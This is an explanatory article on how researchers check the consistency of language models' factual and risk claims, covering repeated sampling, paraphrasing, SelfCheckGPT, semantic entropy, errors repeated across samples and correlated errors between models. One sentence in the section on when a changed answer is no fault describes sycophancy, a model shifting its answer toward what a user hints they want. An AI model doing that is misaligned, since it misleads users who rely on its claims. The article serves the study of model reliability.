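# Checking the consistency of factual and risk claims made by language models

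## What consistency means for a model's claims

Consistency checking is a way to find unreliable statements made by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers ask the model the same question several times, reword it, or add related questions, and then compare the answers. If two answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, so researchers can detect an error without already knowing the correct answer.

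Suppose a patient asks a chatbot whether the drug amantadine is safe for treating fatigue in multiple sclerosis, and it replies that the drug is safe for most people and has mild side effects. A second patient asks whether amantadine is dangerous for the same condition, and the chatbot replies that serious side effects are common and most people should avoid it. A claim is any statement in these replies that a reader can judge on its own. An atomic claim states only one fact. The first reply contains two atomic claims, that the drug is safe for most people and that its side effects are mild. Splitting the reply this way matters because one claim can be true and the other false. The context is everything the model receives along with the question, such as earlier messages, instructions and attached documents. A paraphrase rewords a question but requests exactly the same information, as "Can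 people with multiple sclerosis safely take amantadine for fatigue?" does for the first patient's question. The second patient's question is a near relative of the first, because the same facts settle both but the two yes-or-no answers should be opposite.

Those replies are invented, but real conflicts of this sort are easy to produce. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, filled templates such as "Is X safe for Y?" and "Is X dangerous for Y?" with real treatments and conditions, and gave eight models the same clinical-trial abstracts to answer from. Another model then classified the conclusion of each answer: outcome higher, lower, the same or uncertain. When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the two conclusions matched in 76.2% of pairs. When they asked it once each way, 72.0% matched. The effect of framing is statistically solid but small.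 The baseline is the more striking number, since nearly a quarter of the pairs disagreed although neither the question nor the evidence had changed. (Some of those mismatches may be mild, such as "higher" against "uncertain".)

### Why the answers vary

A language model builds its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) explains that the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, the scores are converted into probabilities, and the software usually picks the next token by a random draw. If the first word of an answer is "Yes" with probability 0.7 and "No" with probability 0.3, two runs will start differently with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next step, so the rest of the answer tends to follow from the first word.

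A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. At temperature zero the software always takes the top-scoring token, but the output can still vary. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports different outputs at this setting across twelve combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests a server handles together). The cause is rounding error, which can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks first. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), one prompt to the small open model Qwen3-8B gave a different answer from the 58th token onward when the server processed eight copies of it together, while batches of 32 and 128 copies matched the original. Because this result comes from a single prompt, it can't be used to estimate how often such differences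 occur.

Rewording a question can also cause inconsistency, because it changes the tokens the model receives and can therefore change the probabilities it computes. Many systems also search a document collection first and add what they find to the context (retrieval-augmented generation), and rewording can change which documents they find. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), researchers at Capital One and the University of Maryland separated these two effects. They switched off random sampling and had the model Llama 3.1 8B answer paraphrased questions from five retrieved Wikipedia passages. On the TriviaQA question set, the average overlap between the passages for two wordings was only 32.5%, counted as shared passages divided by all distinct passages. (Two sets of five that share two passages score 2/8, or 25%.) A judge model scored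 the consistency of the answers at 77.8 out of 100 when the passages could change, and at 88.5 when the researchers kept them fixed. On this set, about half of the inconsistency therefore came from the changing passages and the rest from the wording itself. Some systems search only when the model seems unable to answer from memory, and *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026) shows that a harmless rewrite can also change whether they search.

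### Five requirements

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a general form for consistency rules. Each rule has a relation R between inputs and a relation S that should hold between the outputs whenever R holds. The score is φ = 1[R → S] − 1, where the bracket is 1 if the rule holds and 0 if it fails, so a model scores 0 when it keeps the rule and −1 when it breaks it. If R does not hold, the model cannot break the rule. Most of the checks that researchers run on claims test one of five requirements.

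| Requirement | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| Same answer on repetition | The same question about a drug yields "safe" in one run and "unsafe" in the next |
| Same answer under rewording | "Is it safe?" yields yes, "Can I take it safely?" yields no |
| Agreement across logically linked questions | The model affirms that a drug is unsafe throughout pregnancy and also that it is safe in the seventh month |
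| Agreement among stated probabilities | The model puts the chance of a side effect at 30% and the chance of no side effect at 80% |
| Agreement with outside evidence | The model calls a drug safe and the trial report in hand records serious harm |

For a model's answers to linked questions to be consistent, they must respect entailment. One statement entails another when the second must be true if the first is. The model's probabilities must also be coherent, which means they could all come from one probability distribution. Probabilities of 30% and 80% for two outcomes that cannot both happen are incoherent because they add up to more than 100%.

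Checking a claim against outside evidence tests whether the claim is supported, not whether the model is internally consistent. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists "factuality consistency" beside the logical kinds, but its formula, KB ⊨ A, requires an external knowledge base KB to entail the answer A and does not compare A with another answer from the model. The result depends on the quality and completeness of the knowledge base, and a true claim will fail if the knowledge base does not cover it. The other four requirements need only the model's own output.

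Researchers do not agree on these labels. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency in Language Models*, surveyed work from 2019 to 2025 and found no common definition. Some papers gave none, and some of the definitions contradicted each other. The survey's formal group contains negational consistency (opposite statements get opposite verdicts), symmetric consistency (swapping two inputs does not change the answer), transitive consistency (if X implies Y and Y implies Z, then X implies Z) and semantic consistency (inputs with the same meaning get the same answer). Its informal group contains moral consistency, which means steady values across situations, and "informational" and "factual" consistency, which papers often leave vague. In research on summaries, "factual consistency" usually means that the summary agrees with its source document, whether or not the document is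 true. "Self-consistency" has at least three meanings. The survey records its use for explanations that stay stable across similar inputs, other researchers use it for agreement among repeated answers to one prompt, and Pres and colleagues use it for the entire subject. The internal definitions all require a model's claims to agree wherever meaning or logic says they must.

The formal study of rewording goes back to Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*. They wrote 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations to test an older kind of model that fills in a blank. For example, a model should complete "Seinfeld originally aired on" and "Seinfeld premiered on" with the same network. BERT-large, one of the better models they tried, gave matching answers for 61.1% of pattern pairs. It was right 48.1% of the time on the standard wording,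 but right on every wording only 29.5% of the time. A baseline that always named the most common answer for the relation was 100% consistent but only 23.1% accurate.

An earlier method counted two answers as the same only if their words matched. This works when the model fills in a blank but not when it writes a sentence, because one answer may say "cats" and the other "felines". *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers' meanings instead, and most later work on longer answers does something similar.

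### Consistent or not, right or wrong

The dummy shows that consistency and correctness are separate properties, so there are four possible combinations. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) illustrates two of them with an exam question about a pregnant woman being tested for Lyme disease. The models had to choose a drug from a list, which the researchers shuffled. Llama3-8B chose a wrong answer and changed it when the order changed, so it was inconsistent and wrong. Llama3-8B-Instruct, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions, was consistent and wrong because it always chose tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A model that chose the safer amoxicillin in every order would be consistent and right.

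The remaining case, in which a model is inconsistent but right, is easy to miss. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, asks each medical question in five wordings and calculates the share of answers that agree with the majority. Answers of A, B, B, B, A score 3/5, or 0.6. If B is correct, three users in five get the right answer, but none of them can tell that another wording might have given them a wrong one. Ganesh and colleagues propose classifying such answers as randomness, along with inconsistent wrong answers, because the risk to the next user is the same.

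In Hariprasad's tests, the small model Gemma 2 gave the same wrong answer to all five wordings of 77 out of 200 questions from the US medical licensing exam. The rate may be different in large models, but repeating a question can't reveal a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model gives every time, in a model of any size. Average accuracy can also hide inconsistent answers. On the medical benchmark Med-HALT, Ganesh and colleagues found that changing the prompt format changed a model's answer on more than half of the questions but moved its overall accuracy by less than half a percentage point, because the gains and losses cancelled out. Models that scored 25 to 30% on Med-HALT and another benchmark, TruthfulQA, were consistently right on only 15 to 20% of the questions.

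All four combinations assume that somebody can establish which answer is right. Evidence could in principle establish this for a factual claim, which is a claim about what is or was the case. For example, trial records can show whether "three of the 100 patients in the trial developed a rash" is true. A risk claim states that a harm could occur in a given situation, or how likely it is: "this drug could give you a rash", or "your chance of a rash is 3%". A patient taking the drug and staying well would refute neither claim, which is one reason risk claims are hard to verify. They can still be checked for consistency, because if a model puts the same patient's chance at 3% and then at 30%, with no new information, at least one of those estimates is wrong.

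### When a changed answer is no fault

New evidence should change a model's answers. Pres and colleagues count it as inconsistent when a model learns a fact but doesn't update every answer that depends on it. Correct answers to questions about the present, such as which treatment a guideline currently recommends, can also change over time, so a tester who repeats a question later has to check whether the correct answer has changed. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, researchers asked public chatbots questions about diabetes drugs twice, 14 days apart, and the accuracy ratings of the two answers matched exactly in 67.4% of cases. Guidance on diabetes seldom changes within two weeks, so most of the difference was probably ordinary variation.

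A model can also change its answer without being inconsistent if the question is ambiguous. "Is this drug safe?" has different answers for a healthy adult and a newborn, so a model that assumes a different patient each time is answering different questions. Some questions also have several correct answers. Elazar and colleagues left such relations out of their consistency score, giving the example of countries that border Greece, which include both Albania and Bulgaria. They also did not treat two answers about a person's birthplace as conflicting if one gave the city and the other gave its country.

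Different audiences may need different details. A pharmacist wants the dose and the interactions, while a worried parent wants to know when to call a doctor, but the underlying facts should be the same for both. If a model changes its answer because the user hinted at the one they want, it is being sycophantic, which Pres and colleagues class as a clear failure of consistency. For brainstorming, though, Novikova and colleagues count variety as a benefit.

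### How researchers score a check

A program, often an entailment model, decides whether two sentences conflict. An entailment model takes a pair of sentences and returns the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it, or does neither. For "the drug caused severe rashes" followed by "the drug had side effects", a good model might return 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. In the reverse order, "neither" should get the highest probability, since side effects need not be rashes. Two sentences mean the same if each entails the other, so researchers who want to test for sameness of meaning run the model in both directions. Many recent studies use a general language model instead, as Yun and colleagues did. Both kinds of model make mistakes when judging, and these mistakes affect the consistency score.

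Researchers evaluate a check by comparing the claims it flags with the claims that are wrong. For example, 20 of 100 claims might be wrong, and a check might flag 25 claims, 15 of them wrong. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are wrong, 15/25 or 0.60. Recall is the share of wrong claims that the check flags, 15/20 or 0.75. Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. This check also flags 10 of the 80 correct claims, or 12.5%. If only 2 claims in 100 were wrong and the check still flagged 75% of wrong claims and 12.5% of correct ones, it would flag 1.5 wrong claims and about 12 correct ones on average, and precision would drop to 0.11.

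Most checks produce a score, and their precision and recall depend on the cut-off chosen. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off. It is the chance that the check scores a random error as more suspect than a random correct answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two errors score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the error has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) test a check that puts an on-topic but irrelevant sentence in front of the question and measures how far the answers shift. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, its AUROC averaged 0.823 over 16 models, against 0.792 for plain repetition and 0.490 for the models' self-reported confidence. On high-school statistics questions, the check scored only 0.597.

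A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the claims it gives 80% confidence are true. The usual summary is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model gives ten answers at 0.9 and ten at 0.6, and six of each ten are right, the gaps are 0.3 and 0, and the error is 0.15. On SimpleQA, Wu and colleagues measured an expected calibration error of 0.778 for self-reported confidence and 0.166 for their own score. A good AUROC does not guarantee good calibration. Halving every score leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but a claim that deserved 90% confidence now gets 45%. Calibration also differs from coherence, because measuring it requires an outside record of which claims were true. A desert forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance and no rain a 10% chance every morning is coherent, because the two add up to 100%, but poorly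 calibrated, because it rarely rains there.

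## Asking the same question several times

Checking by repetition relies on a guess that errors come from gaps in the training text. If a fact appeared there many times, one continuation usually has a high probability and nearly every sample contains it. If the training text held little on the subject, many continuations are about equally probable, and the model may invent a different answer each time. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) contrasts "Lionel Messi is a", where "footballer" is a very likely next word, with "John Smith is a", which could continue with almost any profession.

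### Scoring each claim against other samples

Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write 238 main articles in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people, at temperature zero, and 20 more samples on each subject at temperature 1. They compared every sentence of each main article with each of its 20 samples. In the most accurate version of the method, ChatGPT judged whether the sample supported the sentence. A yes counted as 0, a no as 1 and an unclear reply as 0.5, and the sentence's score was the average. If 14 samples support a sentence and six do not, it scores 6/20, or 0.3.

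A version that needs less computation replaces ChatGPT with an entailment model. It divides the probability of contradiction by the combined probability of contradiction and entailment, ignoring the probability of "neither". A sample that doesn't mention the point can therefore get a high inconsistency score. If the entailment model returns 0.05 for entailment, 0.15 for contradiction and 0.80 for neither, the sample contributes 0.75. The ChatGPT version has a similar weakness, because a sample that leaves the point out doesn't support it and so counts as 1.

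Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers measured detection by the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall. The ChatGPT version scored 0.934 and the entailment version 0.925, compared with 0.875 for the best score based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. These results are less impressive given that guessing scores about 0.73, the share of sentences with errors. On a harder task, finding wholly invented sentences in articles that were not invented throughout, the ChatGPT version scored 0.532 and guessing 0.297.

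The method takes a lot of computation. An average article has eight sentences, so comparing each one with 20 samples requires 160 judgements. Most of these may be unnecessary. With four samples instead of 20, the correlation between the articles' scores and the human ratings fell only from 0.783 to 0.765.

*RELIC* (Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) splits the answer into atomic claims instead of scoring whole sentences, and turns each claim into a question. "Rodrigo Hernández is Spanish" becomes "What is Rodrigo's nationality?", and a question-answering program looks for the reply in each of the other samples. "From Spain" supports the claim, "Portuguese" contradicts it, and "European" does neither. The user sees how many samples fall into each group and can open the sentences counted in each.

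Cheng and colleagues scored each claim by the share of 20 extra samples that supported it. On human-labelled biographies, the scores had an AUROC of 0.856 for InstructGPT and 0.764 for ChatGPT. On average, only 56% and 63% of samples, respectively, supported a true claim, since a biography can leave out a true detail. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of falsehood than a high score is of truth.

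A high score did not always mean that a claim was true, either. Of the claims the benchmark labelled false, the researchers checked the 300 with the most support and found that 172 were true and had been mislabelled. The other 128 were real errors that the model repeated. InstructGPT, for example, gave Nashville, a better-known city, as the birthplace of a man from Ripley, Tennessee. Mislabelled claims make a detector look worse than it is, and a benchmark of this kind can contain many of them.

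Ten people also tried the system on a biography of Don Featherstone, the designer of the pink plastic flamingo. When most samples omitted a claim but none contradicted it, some participants deleted the claim, while others kept it if it was a minor detail. One participant changed "2007" to "2000s" because the samples gave different years, all after 2000. Another wouldn't fully trust even unanimous samples, saying, "I have witnessed models confidently making errors."

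### Checking only the key facts

*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of calls by asking about selected details instead of generating whole answers again. Suppose a model writes that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2006. A language tool picks out the key facts ("Argentina", "World Cup" and the list of years), and a small model writes a question for each. The original model answers these questions at low temperature, and GPT-4.1-mini compares the new answers with the original facts. If the model now gives 1978, 1986 and 2022, the years fail the check.

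Facts that match go through a second check, which uses the probabilities of the five most likely tokens when the model regenerated the fact. If a statistical test can't rule out that the five were about equally likely, the method treats the fact as invented. This step raised the score on one question set, WebQA, from 0.56 to 0.66 with Llama 3.1 8B, but it requires token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

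The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, first for Llama 3.1 8B and then for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Test set | Key facts only | SelfCheckGPT with a judging model |
|---|---|---|
| NQ Open (search questions) | 0.73 / 0.80 | 0.76 / 0.80 |
| HotpotQA (multi-step questions) | 0.83 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.82 |
| WebQA (short factual questions) | 0.66 / 0.71 | 0.54 / 0.68 |
| WikiBio (biographies) | 0.86 / 0.85 | 0.92 / 0.90 |

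The key-facts method is about as accurate as SelfCheckGPT on questions and less accurate on biographies. On NQ Open with Llama, it averaged 3.8 model calls per answer, compared with SelfCheckGPT's 20 samples, but the time only fell from 13.4 to 9.5 seconds. The choice of facts does not seem to matter much. When Gupta and colleagues picked words at random instead, the score on NQ Open with Llama was 0.72, almost the same as with key facts. Most of the benefit probably comes from asking narrow questions.

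One reported failure case shows why such a check is hard to score fairly. A model correctly named the Eisenhower Executive Office Building but added that it dates from 1952, when it was actually built from 1871 to 1888. The method flagged the answer because of the date, and the benchmark counted this as a false alarm because the building's name was right.

### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, scored each question by how much its answers varied in meaning, whereas the methods above score claims one at a time. They drew ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each entailed the other, given the question. For example, "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing when the question asks for the capital of France, so they go in the same group.

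Entropy measures the spread. If a meaning c has probability P(c), its surprise is −ln P(c), which is zero for a certain outcome and grows as the outcome becomes less likely. Semantic entropy is the average surprise, with each meaning weighted by its probability:

SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

The full version calculates P(c) by adding the probabilities of the sampled answers in the group, adjusted for length, and rescaling so that the groups total 1. Where a service doesn't provide token probabilities, a discrete version uses the share of sampled answers in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found the two perform about equally well.

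As an example, take their question about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, which is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C. Suppose that six of ten answers name G12C, three name G12D and one names an unrelated protein. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Now suppose that all ten answers name G12D. There is one group with probability 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. Ten correct answers would also give zero, so the score cannot separate the two cases.

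Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets. Entropy over exact wordings, which treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, averaged 0.691. However, grouping answers by meaning can go wrong. For a question about the launch of a television service, some answers were "1998" and others were "1 October 1998". The program put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

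Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for what they call confabulations, which are answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning that another random draw could change them. They state that the measure does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

### Errors that repeat every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common self-consistent errors are. They took a model's answer at temperature zero and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more samples at temperature 0.5. They classed the error as self-consistent if an entailment model judged that all 16 answers had the same meaning, and as inconsistent otherwise.

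A model that gives the same answer 15 times may still answer differently if asked again. If it gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.95, it will give that answer 15 times in a row about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). More errors will also pass as self-consistent at a temperature of 0.5 than at the temperature of 1 that Farquhar and colleagues used.

The study covered five sizes of Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and four sizes of Llama 3.1 and 3.2, from 1 to 70 billion. On SciQ's science questions and TriviaQA's trivia questions, inconsistent errors became much rarer as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed at about the same level or became slightly more frequent. A larger model therefore makes fewer errors in total, but repeating the question will miss a bigger share of them.

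Tan and colleagues do not settle the cause, but suggest misconceptions in the training data as one possibility. This fits with work on prompt multiplicity (whether an error persists when the prompt changes). Ganesh and colleagues found that most errors on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, do persist.

To compare detectors, Tan and colleagues built separate test sets for the two kinds of error, each with an equal number of correct answers. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ:

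| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| Model's own true-or-false judgement | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe on the model's internal states | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| The same probe plus a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

The fall to 0.46 follows partly from how self-consistent errors are defined. The researchers selected errors on which the samples agree, so a score that measures disagreement has none to detect. It can even do worse than guessing, because correct answers sometimes vary a little and then get a higher disagreement score than the errors. The other rows are more informative because those detectors don't count agreement among samples, yet all of them still do worse on self-consistent errors.

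*The Detectability Gap* (2026) reports a similar result for diffusion language models, which produce text by refining a noisy draft instead of adding one token at a time. Errors that recurred across random seeds were harder to detect, both from agreement between runs and from the way the draft developed within a single run.

Newer models still often repeat the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples that 53 people in a graduate computing course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option, graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

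Ding also ran a smaller test on Anthropic's Claude models, with 48 questions and ten samples each. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions and was wrong on 36% of those. The cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 20% of its high-agreement questions. Some of the official GPQA answers may be mistaken, which would inflate all these error rates but would not easily explain why the most consistent model in each family was less reliable than the one below it.

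Reasoning in writing before answering also affects how often a model repeats its errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, so the parameters were the same in both conditions. Althoubi measured the chance that two wrong answers to the same question match. If a model gives four wrong answers and three of them are identical, three of the six pairs match, and the chance is 0.5. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the MATH-500 problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51.

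Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, from 37% to 14% on average. A user of a reasoning model will therefore see fewer errors, but repeating the question is less likely to expose the ones that remain.

### Adding a second model

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to have another model read the answer. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train, on answers labelled right or wrong, to predict errors from a model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing text. The cross-model probe adds a second classifier, trained on the hidden states of a verifier model as it reads the same question and answer. The final score is

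(1 − λ) × (score from the answering model) + λ × (score from the verifier),

where the researchers choose the weight λ on a separate set of labelled examples. The verifier reads the answer once and writes nothing, so this is much cheaper than sampling from two models or having one cross-examine the other.

The second model improved the detection of self-consistent errors in all 16 comparisons, which covered four answering models, two question sets, and probes trained on either the same question set or the other one. The gains in AUROC ranged from 0.015 to 0.10. For Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, AUROC rose from 0.79 to 0.87 with training on SciQ and from 0.73 to 0.83 with training on TriviaQA. The method needs labelled answers and access to hidden states, so an outsider can't apply the full version to a closed commercial model. An outsider could still use a probe on the second model alone, because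 that model only needs the text of the answer.

### Do different models make the same errors?

The case for a second model depends on the two models failing on different questions. As evidence, Tan and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. But Llama 3.1 70B is five times as large and presumably answered many of the other questions correctly, so the figure is weak evidence of how often two models agree when both are wrong.

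*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On questions with three wrong options, random wrong choices would match a third of the time, but many pairs of models matched considerably more often. Agreement on errors was higher for models from the same developer or with the same architecture, and for more accurate models. Two related Llama models chose the same wrong option 97% of the time.

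Tests from 2026 also found that models often choose the same wrong answer. Ding found that GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Each model's preference for certain letters would account for about five matches. For Claude Opus 4.7, it was six of 12, compared with about three expected, but 12 questions are too few to rule out chance. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

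These tests are all multiple-choice, so every model can choose the same plausible but wrong option. Tan and colleagues used free-text answers, which allow more varied mistakes, so their 9.6% is consistent with the much higher rates here.

Similar training data is a plausible cause of shared errors, but the evidence is indirect. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions, and suggests overlapping training text as one explanation. However, the paper calculates each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. Two forecasters who always said 50% would therefore have perfectly correlated errors, even if they shared no training data.

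Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested whether it helps to pair models from different families. They gave 15 open models true and false claims to judge. If two models accept a share p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4% of false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.36 within model families with one type of probe, which raises the share to 9.8%. Their average across families was 0.26, which gives 8.2%. If the model from the other family is slightly worse and accepts 25% of false claims, the share rises to 9.5%, so almost all of the benefit of using a different family disappears. The measured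 differences were also small. Pairs from different families jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With another type of probe, the order reversed: 8.9% for different families and 8.4% for the same family.

The cross-model probe may therefore work mainly because the verifier is better at recognising errors, rather than because it is a different model. Some of Tan and colleagues' results fit that explanation. When Llama 3.1 70B was given Qwen2.5-7B's answers to SciQ questions, a probe on the verifier alone detected self-consistent errors with an AUROC of 0.874, and adding the answering model's probe only raised this to 0.879. With Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier, the best weight for the answering model's probe was zero. The results with small verifiers are harder to explain this way. Two models with 3 billion parameters each scored about 0.813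 alone, below the answering model's 0.825. Combining each verifier's probe with the answering model's raised the score to 0.836 for the verifier from the same family and 0.845 for the one from a different family. Averaging two imperfect scores may account for part of that gain.

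## Changing the wording or the surrounding text

A model that gives the same wrong answer each time a question is repeated word for word may answer correctly when the question is phrased differently. To catch such errors, researchers reword the question or change the text around it and check whether the answer stays the same.

### Measuring the effect of paraphrases

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave 13 models factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and math questions from GSM8K and MATH-500. The models range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and include open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families.

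GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, following cues such as reordering the clauses or using a polite tone. The researchers removed a paraphrase if it shared at least 80% of its words with the original, if GPT-4.1 mini judged that it asked for something different, or if an entailment model did not find that the two entailed each other. About eight paraphrases per question remained on GSM8K. The models answered with random sampling switched off. Four of the 13 models also judged the factual answers, labelling each as correct, incorrect or not attempted (for replies such as "I don't know").

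A small example shows how the metrics work. Suppose a model answers four questions in three wordings each:

| Question | Original wording | Paraphrase 1 | Paraphrase 2 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | right | right | right |
| 2 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 3 | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| 4 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

Six of the 12 answers are right, so average accuracy is 50%. The model answers three of the four questions correctly at least once (75%), but only one correctly every time (25%). Faghih and colleagues call the difference between these two figures the reliability gap. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the label for the original wording differs from the majority label. Here it is 50%, because the labels differ on questions 2 and 3. These differences don't affect accuracy, which is 50% for both the original and majority labels,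 because the gain on question 2 cancels the loss on question 3.

In the study, average accuracy over all wordings usually stayed within 5 percentage points of accuracy on the original wording, and never differed by more than 7.3. However, the mismatch rate reached 23.3%, and up to 47.6% of the sets of wordings contained conflicting labels, both for Qwen3 0.6B, the smallest model. GPT-4.1 had a mismatch rate of 13.9% on SimpleQA, 9.1% on TruthfulQA and under 5% on the two mathematics sets.

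The mismatch rate counts every changed label, whether the model lost a correct answer, gained one, or switched between a wrong answer and no answer. In the majority vote, GPT-4.1 lost the correct label on 11.3% of the SimpleQA questions it had first answered correctly (4.3% of all questions) and gained it on 7.2% of those it had first missed (4.4% of all questions), so its accuracy hardly changed. These changes account for 8.8 points of its 13.9% mismatch rate, and the other 5 points or so must be switches between a wrong answer and no answer. Qwen3 1.7B got only 1.1% of SimpleQA right, so nearly all of its 21.8% mismatch rate must come from such switches.

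The reliability gap is large even for the better models. These are the results on TruthfulQA, in percent:

| Model | Original wording | Average over wordings | Correct at least once | Correct every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9 | 28.8 | 47.8 | 15.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 52.3 | 51.0 | 69.0 | 29.8 |
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 55.8 | 72.2 | 40.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 76.3 | 73.7 | 85.7 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 65.2 | 61.3 | 75.5 | 44.1 |
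| Qwen3 32B with reasoning | 81.8 | 80.3 | 87.6 | 69.8 |

The table also suggests that some of the published conflict rates are too low. If GPT-4.1 is right at least once on 85.7% of questions and every time on 58.5%, at least 27.2% of its sets must contain conflicting labels, but the paper reports 21.0%.

The last two columns depend on how many wordings the researchers try. If a model had an independent 50% chance of being right on each wording of a question, then with three wordings it would answer 87.5% of questions correctly at least once and 12.5% correctly every time. With eight wordings, the figures would be 99.6% and 0.4%, although the model would be equally reliable in both cases. So these measures can't be compared between studies that use different numbers of wordings.

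Faghih and colleagues treat a correct answer to any wording of a question as evidence that the model has the knowledge but can't always retrieve it. They argue that a lucky guess is unlikely when the model has to write the answer itself, since there are thousands of cities it could name as the capital of France. But a model that has narrowed the answer to three or four plausible candidates will sometimes guess correctly in eight tries.

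In a further experiment, the researchers had seven models write their own paraphrases before answering questions from SimpleQA. Six got more questions right, but several did so largely by declining less often. GPT-3.5 went from 9.2% correct and 39.5% wrong to 12.3% correct and 68.2% wrong, so the share of its attempted answers that were right fell from 19% to 15%. GPT-4.1 improved from 39.4% to 41.8% correct with almost no increase in wrong answers, still well short of the 49.2% of questions it answered correctly in at least one wording.

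Larger Qwen3 models were generally more consistent. Reasoning in writing also generally helped, but its effect depended on the task. It cut Qwen3 32B's mismatch rate from 13.7% to 9.5% on TruthfulQA but raised it from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA, where three of the five smaller sizes also got worse with reasoning. Reasoning probably helps more when the model can work out the answer than when it has to recall an obscure fact.

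### When a paraphrase changes the question

On GSM8K, rewording lowered average accuracy for all 13 models, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. Models may have memorised some of the original problems from their training data, but this can't fully explain the instability, because they also answered some problems correctly only after rewording. Some paraphrases may also have changed the meaning of the question slightly, in which case the model was right to change its answer.

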